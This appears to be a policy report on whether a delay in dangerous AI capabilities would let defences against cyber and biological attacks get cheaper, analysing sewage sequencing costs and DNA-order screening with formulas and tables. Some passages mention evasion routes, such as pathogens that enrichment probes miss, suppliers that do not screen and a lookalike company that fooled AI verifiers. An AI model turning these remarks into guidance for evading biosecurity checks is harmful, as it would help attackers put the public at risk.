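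Developers, security firms and operators would then adapt general models into tools for particular settings, and test them on replicas before using them on real equipment. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems, and one of the teams is building digital replicas of hospitals for testing. Finally, engineers would install the tools on site with the organisations' staff, because few hospitals can compete with banks for security experts.

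Their warning about wasted time also draws on the pandemic. China kept Covid-19 out for two years, but it vaccinated too few of its elderly people, and its vaccines were less effective than some foreign ones. Many people died when the restrictions ended. A restriction on AI could likewise end with hospitals no better protected than at the start.

However, the programme would be slow. Ee and Kraprayoon say that training skilled staff could take years, but they expect open models to lag the frontier by only about eight months, which is slightly longer than recent estimates of the lag in hacking ability. A programme that began the day a model was announced would probably help more with the next model than with that one.

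The record since April suggests that wider access should come with more people to write and install fixes. A thousand more organisations searching the same open-source code would mostly add to the 4,458 reports already awaiting a patch. Defenders without access would gain more from practising how to keep inventories and test and install updates, and most of that work doesn't require the most capable model.

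## The cost of detecting new pathogens by sequencing

Defenders cannot develop a specific countermeasure to a virus that does not exist yet, so defence against an engineered pathogen depends heavily on detecting an outbreak while it is small. The standard laboratory test, PCR, copies and detects a chosen stretch of genetic material. As Matus and Harrison (2026) point out in *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering*, the laboratory must therefore choose which virus to look for before testing. Untargeted (or metagenomic) sequencing reads whatever genetic material is in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. Sequencing is also known for its falling price, which makes it a promising case for the claim that defence gets cheaper during a delay.

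### From a sewage sample to an alarm

CASPER, a network of American laboratories, looks for pathogens in city sewage. One member is the non-profit SecureBio, whose detection team was called the Nucleic Acid Observatory until recently. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes the process. Partners collect wastewater every week, usually from treatment plants. A laboratory extracts the genetic material with methods that favour viruses without targeting particular ones. A sequencing machine then produces about a billion read pairs per sample. Each pair is two short sequences from the ends of one fragment.

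Software compares the reads with the genomes of known pathogens and raises an alert if any match a dangerous one. It also looks for chimeras, reads in which genetic material from different sources is joined in a way that suggests engineering. When it flags a chimera, a second program searches the data for overlapping reads and reconstructs the surrounding genome. The network once found an engineered cytomegalovirus this way. The virus was harmless and came from vaccine research near one of the sites.

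More sequencing produces more flags that a person has to judge. SecureBio (2026) reports that general-purpose AI models now handle the clear-cut cases, which has cut the human workload by about 80%.

A natural virus unlike any known one is harder to recognise, because its reads match nothing in the databases and show no sign of engineering. Software can instead look for sequences that become steadily more common. *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection* notes that this approach is more vulnerable to noise, since the mix of microbes in sewage changes for many reasons besides a spreading virus.

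Laboratories can also sequence samples from patients. Cooke says in *Preparing for the unknown* that some clinics already do this on a small scale, for example when travellers return to Britain with a fever. Patient samples contain far more of the pathogen, but somebody has to fall ill and see a doctor first.

SecureBio's Boston programme avoids that wait by pooling nasal swabs from volunteers. According to its *Piloting a promising approach to pathogen early warning*, swabs from infected people readily reveal many respiratory viruses that are scarce in sewage. In November 2025, the programme had four field workers and was collecting 300 to 800 swabs a week (Nucleic Acid Observatory, 2025). If one person in 1,000 carries a virus, 500 random swabs have a 39% chance of including at least one carrier, and the chance falls to 5% if one in 10,000 carries it. Cheaper sequencing does little to improve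 those odds, because the main expense is reaching more people.

### Why rare viruses cost more to find

Suppose an alarm requires K reads from a virus. Each week's virus reads are roughly proportional to that week's new infections, so the running total is proportional to the share of the population infected so far. The number of reads needed each week is then

n = K × 1% / (RA × c)

where c is the share of people infected by the time of the alarm. RA is the share of all reads that come from the virus in a week when 1% of the population catches it. Finding a virus when a tenth as many people have caught it takes ten times as many reads, and so does finding one that is ten times scarcer in sewage.

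In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated RA from 481 samples in four earlier studies. They combined the reads with local infection estimates for 11 viruses in a statistical model that let RA differ between viruses, studies and sampling sites. For SARS-CoV-2, the Covid-19 virus, RA ranged from 3.8 in ten billion to 2.4 in ten million. With K set at 100, detection at 1% infected would take about 430 million reads a week at the highest RA and 260 billion at the lowest.

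That 600-fold gap is bigger than any price change a delay could bring. Some of it probably comes from the sewers, where rainwater, industrial waste and slow flow dilute or destroy viral material, and some from laboratory methods. If better methods could close even part of it, they would save more money than years of falling prices would.

Grimm and colleagues then estimated the yearly cost of monitoring one site, including laboratory processing and sequencing. The table gives their results for the three American datasets. For the last two rows, the laboratory first enriches the sample with probes that capture the genetic material of about 40 respiratory viruses.

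| Virus and method | Share infected at detection | Southern California | Northern California | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, untargeted | 1% | $52,200 | $86,800 | $141,000 |
| Norovirus, untargeted | 0.01% | $141,000 | $144,000 | $5.91 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, untargeted | 1% | $271,000 | $144,000 | $11.8 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, untargeted | 0.01% | $7.87 million | $1.98 million | Over $1 billion |
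| SARS-CoV-2, enriched | 1% | $101,000 | $69,100 | No data |
| SARS-CoV-2, enriched | 0.01% | $287,000 | $69,100 | No data |

In a city of a million people, 1% means 10,000 infections and 0.01% means 100. Norovirus, a stomach bug, is cheap to find because infected people shed large amounts of it into the sewers. Enrichment cuts the cost of catching SARS-CoV-2 at 0.01% by about 96%, but only because the probes were designed for that virus, among others. They weren't designed for norovirus, and its relative abundance fell fivefold in one enriched dataset and rose 25-fold in the other. An attacker trying to avoid detection would presumably choose a pathogen the probes miss.

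The formula also gives the number of people infected before CASPER's billion read pairs a week would reveal a virus. If a read pair counts as one read, a virus like SARS-CoV-2 would reach 100 reads after about 4,300 infections in a city of a million with the northern Californian data, and after 17,000 with the southern Californian data. With the Ohio data it would never reach 100. A virus like norovirus would reach 100 reads after fewer than 100 infections with either Californian dataset. These infection counts are proportional to K, which Grimm and colleagues varied from 10 to 1,000. An alert for a well-known virus might need only a few clear reads.

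### A famous price curve

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked what its sequencing centres spent from 2001 to 2022. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio) gives the full series. The price per million bases of raw sequence is a better guide to the cost of sequencing sewage than the better-known price per human genome, which also depends on how many times a centre reads each base. That number rose from six to 30 when the technology changed in 2008. The last column shows how much six months at each rate would multiply the cost-exchange ratio R if sequencing were the defender's only expense and attack costs stayed constant.

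| Period | Price per million bases | Continuous yearly rate | Yearly fall | Six-month factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $5,292 to $397 | 0.43 | 35% | 1.24 |
| October 2007 to January 2012 | $397 to $0.09 | 2.0 | 86% | 2.7 |
| January 2012 to May 2022 | $0.09 to $0.006 | 0.26 | 23% | 1.14 |
| Whole series | $5,292 to $0.006 | 0.66 | 48% | 1.39 |

A six-month delay would nearly triple R at the rate prices fell in the four years to 2012, but would raise it by 14% at the rate they fell over the following decade. The average for the whole series describes neither period well. Prices fell sharply after 2007 because the centres replaced the method used in the Human Genome Project with machines that read millions of fragments at once, and no comparable replacement followed.

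Even in the slow decade from 2012 to 2022, much of the fall in price came between April and July 2015, when a new generation of Illumina machines came into use and the price dropped from $0.05 to $0.015. Without that quarter, the yearly rate for the decade would have been about 0.15. A six-month delay during the decade would most likely not have included that drop.

More recent prices come from buyers and sellers, who count costs differently from NHGRI. *Sequencing Costs*, a guide for researchers, gives about $3 per billion bases on most leading machines in August 2025, half of NHGRI's last figure of $6. That would be a yearly rate of decline of 0.21. But NHGRI's figure includes labour, equipment and overheads, while the guide prices sample preparation separately, so the like-for-like fall may be smaller.

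Manufacturers claim faster progress. *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024), an article by the sequencing-machine maker Complete Genomics, describes a move from the $1,000 genome to one below $100. A fall from NHGRI's $562 in May 2022 to $100 in September 2024 would imply a yearly rate of 0.74. However, such advertised prices generally cover the chemicals for a full run, but not staff or the machine itself.

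By early 2025, the Nucleic Acid Observatory was paying under $1,000 per billion read pairs, an eighth of what it had estimated two years before. Taken literally, that is a continuous rate of decline of 1.04 per year. Some of the drop may reflect a cautious first estimate, though, since the comparison is between an early planning figure and an actual price.

### What operating networks have found

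*Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) presents CASPER's first two years, with 1,206 samples from 27 sites serving 13 million people. Virus levels in the data rose and fell with PCR results and clinical cases for Covid-19, influenza A and RSV, a common respiratory virus. The network also detected West Nile virus, measles, and H5N1 bird flu during the first outbreaks in dairy cattle.

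The first measles detection came from a single case in an area of more than a million people, a far better result than the estimates for SARS-CoV-2 would suggest. However, a network that tests often enough will sometimes catch a lone case by luck. SecureBio had detected measles 21 times by March 2026. It cautions that measuring the network's sensitivity would also require knowing how many cases in the monitored areas went undetected.

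The time from collecting a sample to notifying health officials also matters. CASPER's fastest is seven days, and SecureBio thinks three is achievable with heavy investment. If infections double every week, they grow by only 35% in three days, so the shorter wait would reduce the number infected at notification by a third. Achieving the same reduction with deeper sequencing would take about 50% more reads.

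In Britain, UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026) describes PRISM, a government programme that tests one wastewater sample for many pathogens. In its development phase, which began in April 2025, PRISM tracked different strains of norovirus. UKHSA now has £3 million over two years to extend it to hospital sewers and busy places such as transport hubs. UKHSA says the technology has the potential to find Ebola or Lassa fever early, but neither disease has spread in Britain, so no outbreak there has tested this.

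### From the price of reads to the cost of a system

As with software fixes, cheaper sequencing reduces only part of the total cost. If sequencing makes up half of a programme's cost and its price halves, the total falls by a quarter. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Cost Estimate* (2024) separates the cost per read from the cost of collecting and processing each sample. A working system also has costs for permissions, computer analysis, human review and contact with health departments.

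CASPER has not published its full budget, so sequencing's share of the cost can only be estimated by a rough comparison. Sequencing one sample a week to a depth of a billion read pairs, at $1,000 per billion, costs $52,000 a year. The American national wastewater system, which relies mainly on PCR, costs about $125 million a year for more than 1,300 sites, according to The Independent's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease surveillance*. That is about $96,000 per site. Untargeted sequencing, if added to a typical site, would make up roughly a third of the combined cost.

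Reads account for a much larger share of the cost in a system designed to catch rare viruses very early. In Grimm and colleagues' northern Californian estimate, nearly all of the $1.98 million pays for reads. The enriched version costs only $69,100 at both detection targets, because one run a week on the smallest machine produces more than enough reads for either. A lower price per read would hardly change that cost, because the programme would still have to pay for a whole run each week.

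Defenders could also keep spending the same amount and buy more reads as prices fall. Twice as many reads bring the alarm forward by the time infections take to double. If prices fall at the 2012 to 2022 rate, the same budget buys 14% more reads after six months, which would bring the alarm forward by 1.3 days if infections double every week.

The gain is larger for a slow epidemic. The Nucleic Acid Observatory worries especially about a "stealth" pathogen that spreads like a faster HIV, infecting many people before anyone becomes seriously ill. If infections double every three months, the same 14% brings the alarm forward by about 17 days. Doctors might also take years to notice such a disease, so a sewage alarm would come much earlier than a warning from them.

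### What an early alarm can prevent

Detection stops an attack only if someone acts on it, so for an early-warning system, D is best defined as the cost of monitoring divided by the number of outbreaks it helps to stop before they become epidemics. If nobody can act on an alarm, that number is zero and D is infinite, even if sequencing is cheap.

In 2013, Israel's routine tests found poliovirus in sewage from the town of Rahat. The government quickly gave children oral vaccine, and no child was paralysed. The vaccine already existed, and health workers knew how to deliver it. In August 2025, sewage in Mesa County, Colorado, tested positive for measles about a week before doctors confirmed two cases. Officials traced 225 of the patients' contacts and found five more cases.

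Stored sewage samples from Oregon contained measles virus about ten weeks before the first cases of an outbreak were reported, but researchers tested them only afterwards. The outbreak reached 30 confirmed cases in a community that rarely sought medical care, and officials needed 15 weeks to stop it. Even a timely result might not have led people there to accept testing or vaccination.

A new pathogen would be harder to contain. Suppose infections double every week and an alarm comes at 100 infections. If officials can isolate cases effectively within two weeks, they face 400 infections. If they have to wait 100 days for a new vaccine and nothing else slows the spread, they face about two million. An alarm one week earlier halves both numbers, but one million infections are still far more than contact tracers can handle. Stockpiled respirators would help in either case if people wore them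 before the numbers got that high.

Estimates of the value of early warning assume an effective response. Nascimento de Lima, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Sustaining Wastewater Surveillance Capabilities in the U.S.*, cite their own estimate that a national wastewater system could bring net benefits of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of a pandemic like Covid-19. The current American system costs $0.85 a year for each person it covers, so it could pay for itself even if such pandemics were centuries apart. The $1,500 estimate would be far too high if the government received the warning and did little.

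A delay might therefore help more if governments used it to improve their response to outbreaks. If the chance of containing a detected outbreak rose from 10% to 20%, D would halve, just as it would if the whole monitoring system cost half as much.

### A range for d

The next table gives three values for *d*, assuming that the system's sensitivity, the quality of the response and the costs other than sequencing do not change.

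| Case | Yearly rate for sequencing price | Sequencing's share of total cost | Fall in total after six months | d, per year | R is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.13 | One third | 2% | 0.04 | 1.02 |
| Middle | 0.26 | Half | 6% | 0.13 | 1.07 |
| High | 1.04 | Four fifths | 32% | 0.8 | 1.48 |

The low case uses the NHGRI rate from July 2015 to May 2022, the middle case uses the rate from 2012 to 2022, and the high case uses the Nucleic Acid Observatory's eightfold drop. The middle case seems most reasonable for a network like CASPER. Another technological leap like the one from 2007 to 2012 would multiply R by 1.46 in six months if sequencing were half of the cost, but planners can't count on one when setting a delay. Automation could also lower the other costs, as it has already done for reviewing flags. The multipliers assume that attack costs stay constant, and there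 is no reliable trend for these costs in biology.

New funding can expand a network more in six months than falling prices can. Suppose a site costs $104,000 a year, half of it for sequencing. In the middle case, falling prices would let a network of 27 sites add about two more after six months on the same budget. An extra $1.5 million would more than double the network by running another 29 sites for those six months, but keeping them open for the next six would require the same amount again.

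Sequencing networks can expand quickly. The Nucleic Acid Observatory received a one-year grant of $3 million in early 2025 to increase its sequencing. Its *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) reports 487 billion read pairs from April to June, twice as many as in the previous quarter, and six additional sampling areas. By February 2026, one of CASPER's partner laboratories had expanded weekly sampling to 30 sites in 11 states, according to Lungfish Science's *Lungfish 2025 annual report* (2026).

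Funding can also fall faster than the price of sequencing. A proposed federal budget would cut funding for the American wastewater monitoring system from about $125 million a year to $25 million, and most state programmes depend entirely on federal money. If sequencing makes up half of a system's cost, even free sequencing could not make up for an 80% cut.

R barely reflects the benefit of adding sites, because twice as many sites cost about twice as much and catch about twice as many outbreaks, which leaves D roughly the same. CASPER's 27 sites serve about 4% of Americans, and another 29 of similar size would raise that to about 8%. An outbreak that began elsewhere would eventually reach a monitored city, but it would do so sooner if there were more sites. The best places to add them are probably treatment plants that already collect samples for PCR, where much of the cost other than sequencing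 is already paid.

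## The cost of screening DNA orders

Sewage monitoring can detect an engineered virus only after people have caught it. Checks on DNA orders could stop an attack earlier, because someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic code usually needs custom-made DNA. Specialised companies make DNA to the sequence a customer uploads and send it by post. Almost all of it is used in ordinary work on vaccines, diagnostic tests, crops and enzymes, so suppliers have to find the very few dangerous orders among many harmless ones.

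### How a supplier checks an order

In 2023 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recommended that suppliers check each sequence, verify each customer's identity, and find out whether the customer has a legitimate use for any sequence that raises concern. Several of the largest suppliers had already formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agree to screen orders and customers.

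Software first compares a DNA order with lists of pathogen and toxin sequences, as *CRC-Screen* (2026) describes. If it finds a close match, it flags the order for an expert. Many matches are harmless because dangerous microbes share basic genes with safe ones, and the expert can release those orders.

If the match is a real hazard, the supplier vets the customer. A university group working on a vaccine may have good reason to order a gene from a regulated virus. The reviewer confirms that the customer works where they claim to, checks sanctions lists, looks for related publications and may ask for proof of biosafety approval. The supplier then ships the order or refuses it.

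A longer list of hazards does not always improve screening. Asimov Press points out that a database of every gene in every regulated pathogen would flag many harmless orders and still miss toxins from organisms that nobody has studied.

### Cost per order

The average cost of screening an order is

c = s + f × h × w

where s is the software cost per order, f the share of orders flagged, h the hours needed to review a flagged order and w the reviewer's hourly cost. If the software is free, 5% of orders raise a flag and each takes an hour at $100, screening costs $5 per order. Halving the flag rate saves $2.50, and so does halving the review time.

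Published estimates differ widely. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* says suppliers flag about 5% of orders, and each flag can take several hours to resolve. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) estimates that suppliers will flag 0.5–4% of orders under new rules, at €100 per flagged order. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, cite a British cost model from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* reports a test of SecureDNA, a free automated system, on more than 150,000 sequences that suppliers had made for real customers.

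| Estimate | Share flagged | Review per flagged order | Review cost averaged over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Practical Questions* | About 5% of orders | Several hours | About $8 (assuming three hours at $54) |
| RAND | 0.5–4% of orders | €100 | €0.50 to €4 |
| British model | About 1.3% of orders (implied) | £73 | £0.95 |
| SecureDNA | 0.85% of sequences | Not measured | Not measured |

The SecureDNA figure looks low partly because it counts sequences, and one order can contain many. If each sequence had a 0.85% chance of being flagged, independent of the others, an order of six sequences would have a 5% chance of containing at least one flagged sequence. In practice, flags probably cluster in orders from laboratories that study pathogens.

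Compliance staff produced RAND's flag rates by forecasting how suppliers would behave if they faced legal penalties. RAND's estimate of €100 per customer check is deliberately on the high side, since some companies put the cost at $20. RAND expects reviewers to release 95–99% of flagged orders, so most of the money would go on clearing harmless ones.

Suppliers disagree about how burdensome the cost of screening is. In interviews for *Screening State of Play*, three IGSC members with their own databases said screening was not too costly, while the other established members noticed the expense. A few said the largest cost was the time spent on human review. Seven of the organisations interviewed passed at least some of the cost on to customers.

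### Which parts can get cheaper

In the British model, software costs £0.10 per order and customer checks cost £0.95, so free software would save less than a tenth of the £1.05 total. It may help a new supplier more, because building and maintaining a hazard database is expensive for a company with few orders. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) say in *Competitive Compliance* that free tools have significantly reduced the cost of compliance, but that reviewing flagged orders generally still requires highly skilled people.

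Better hazard lists can reduce the number of reviews. In the SecureDNA test, about a sixth of the flagged sequences came from regulated microbes but could not make another organism more dangerous. Leaving these out would save work at little risk. Over half of the flagged sequences came from unregulated viruses that can infect humans. Leaving those out would save far more work, but it would weaken protection, and several suppliers had specifically asked for alerts about them.

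AI can do part of the customer check. Acelas and colleagues tested five language models on 41 profiles based on real researchers. The models had to verify affiliations and email addresses, search sanctions lists and find related work. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, was right about whether to raise a concern in 90.2% of checks, compared with 89.0% for human experts. Using it cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18.

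About $1.08 of that $1.18 pays for a person to read the AI's report and decide what to do, so even free AI would cut the cost by only another 8%. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the human experts were two of the study's own authors, not trained screeners, and had less detailed instructions than the models.

Deception is a more serious problem. In one small test, a made-up customer claimed to work for a company whose name and web address resembled those of a real Belgian one. Eight of the ten AI set-ups accepted the real company's details as confirmation of the customer's claim. A screening tool that is cheap because most customers are honest may do much worse against the few who lie.

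### A fixed cost in a falling price

Screening an order takes roughly the same work whether the DNA is cheap or expensive. Langenkamp's *Clarifying DNA Screening* gives an older price of 7–9 cents per base pair (one unit of the sequence). At 8 cents, a gene of 1,000 base pairs costs $80, and $5 of screening adds 6% to the price. If the price fell to 2 cents per base pair, the gene would cost $20 and the same screening would add 25%.

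A supplier that skips screening can therefore undercut its rivals by a growing percentage as DNA gets cheaper. The cost of screening would have to fall as fast as the price of DNA to keep the share at 6%. Cheaper DNA also lowers A, the attacker's cost, though a biological attack requires more than materials.

### Updating the software for AI-designed proteins

Comparing orders with a list of known hazards works less well if a dangerous protein no longer resembles anything on the list. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues found that screening programs could not reliably recognise AI-designed versions of hazardous proteins. After developers updated their software, it caught, on average, about 97% of the designs most likely to have kept the original protein's function.

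The update let each check detect more, but a curve based on the price of a check would have shown almost no progress. Suppose a program caught half of these designs before the update. If attempts were independent, a successful order would have taken two tries on average before the update and 33 afterwards, a 17-fold rise. Real attempts are not independent, because a customer who set off several alarms would attract attention. But even a much smaller change would affect the cost-exchange ratio R more than a modest saving on reviews.

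Screening software is easier to update than most of the systems that hackers attack, because a few developers supply many companies. But new design tools may require further updates. Delaying the public release of such a tool would be most useful if screening developers could test their software against it in the meantime.

### Suppliers that do not screen

Better screening software helps only if DNA suppliers use it. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Swiss-based organisation that develops screening standards and tools, has mapped about 1,000 suppliers in 81 countries, according to RAND. The map lists 69 companies known to screen and 16 known not to. The practices of the rest are largely unknown.

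Coverage looks much higher when measured by sales, because the largest companies screen their orders. Five IGSC members account for roughly 45–50% of the world's gene-synthesis revenue. The consortium has long claimed that its members together account for about 80%, but RAND notes that this figure dates from 2009 and that nobody has verified it.

If attackers chose suppliers in proportion to sales, screening that covered 80% of sales and caught 90% of dangerous orders would stop 72% of attempts. Improving the software to catch 97% would raise that to 78%, while extending screening to every supplier instead would raise it to 90%. If attackers knew which suppliers did not screen, they could order from those, and better software would not stop them.

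For this reason, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. Its other goals for 2030 include having more than 80% of companies screen orders and 90% of suppliers correctly identify hazards in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) repeats these goals from an earlier strategy, IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, which estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work on the problem full-time.

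Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, which creates another gap in screening because no outside company has to handle the order. Manufacturers can build screening into new machines, but that does not add it to those already in laboratories.

### The rules in late 2026

The United States has tied its rules to research funding. According to ASPR's government page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, an April 2024 framework required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that screened orders. A May 2025 executive order required agencies to revise or replace the framework. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

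*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes a policy that allows grantees to buy DNA, and benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers and check every order of 50 or more units with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. Violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

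The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s news report, adds that the policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and only encourages manufacturers to replace or buy back older machines. It also quotes criticism from the biosecurity experts Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who thinks the 50-unit threshold leaves a way around the checks, and Drew Endy of Stanford, who doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work.

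A Senate bill that Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Secretary to require gene-synthesis providers to screen orders, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A similar bill is before the House, and NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in its next term.

The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which was still a draft when Acelas and colleagues published their study in July 2026. Britain issued screening guidance in October 2024 but does not require suppliers to follow it. Britain's science ministry, DSIT, has since worked with RAND Europe on a survey that asks users of synthetic DNA for their views on screening policy.

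### Is cost or the law the main obstacle?

Many suppliers want binding rules. Gammack, who heads a company that already screens, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, while a competitor that skips it may win the order. He thinks both participation and the technology need to improve, but that participation has to become mandatory.

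Suppliers that already screen also have a commercial interest in supporting a legal requirement, because it would raise their competitors' costs more than their own. The US government's guidance is unlikely to add to the burden on major suppliers, which already do similar checks, according to ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions*. *Practical Questions* warns that smaller companies may become less competitive. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) lists among the main policy challenges the risk that companies will shape the rules in their own favour.

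Biosecurity researchers mostly support a screening requirement too. Life scientists, technologists and former White House officials signed an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (GEN, June 2026). Acelas and colleagues focus more on cost, which they call a major barrier to wider screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins supports screening but would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, because people can modify DNA without ordering it.

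A supplier can pass on the cost of screening more easily if the law makes its rivals screen too. Suppose a supplier earns $8 on an $80 gene. If it spent $5 on screening and its rivals did not screen, it would lose most of that profit, but if they all had to screen, they could all raise their prices. RAND estimates that mandatory screening would raise the total cost of ordering DNA by about 20%. DNA usually makes up less than 1% of a research budget, so research costs would usually rise by at most about 0.2%.

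The main obstacle therefore seems to be that no law requires screening, at least for suppliers that compete on price. Even if the software is free, suppliers must still pay for review, and those that gain nothing from screening have little reason to do so. Cheaper screening would, however, make a law easier to pass and less harmful to small companies.

### What six months could change

The next table applies three assumptions to the British cost of £1.05 per order. In the low case, the cost stays the same. The middle case assumes that the £73 for a flagged order includes the public-records check that AI made about $13 (£10) cheaper. The high case assumes that better hazard lists and AI together halve the cost of review.

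| Case | Cost per order after six months | d, per year | R is multiplied by (constant attack costs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | £1.05 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Middle | £0.92 | 0.26 | 1.14 |
| High | £0.58 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The middle and high cases describe one-time savings, so d would not stay at those values over several years. The savings would help a supplier that already screens orders stop more attacks only if it spent them on better checks.

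New rules could have a larger effect. RAND modelled three policies for the EU and estimated how many more attacks each would prevent than current practice does. The last column shows each policy's cost per additional attack prevented.

| EU policy | Extra attacks stopped | Average cost per year | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | 1% | €38 million | €38 million |
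| Condition of research funding | 6% | €140 million | €23 million |
| Mandatory screening | 35% | €660 million | €19 million |

Moving from a funding condition to mandatory screening would lower the cost per attack stopped by about a fifth and raise the average number of attacks per success from 1.06 to 1.54. Together, these changes would multiply R by about 1.8, the same as in the high case for cheaper screening, but mandatory screening would also cut the share of attacks that succeed from 94% to 65%.

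These estimates depend heavily on expert judgement. RAND's 90% interval for mandatory screening runs from 23% to 49%. Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for screening, commissioned the study. Most of the attackers who still succeed in the model order from suppliers outside the EU. The spending also reduces laboratory accidents, so counting all of it as defence against attacks overstates D.

A new requirement can rarely go from proposal to enforcement in six months. A six-month delay in the arrival of a dangerous capability could still help if an existing rule took effect in the meantime. The American policy is due to be in full force in October 2027, so if the capability would otherwise arrive in April 2027, the delay would give suppliers and NIST time to finish. If it would otherwise arrive in January 2027, the delay would end in July, before the policy was fully in force.
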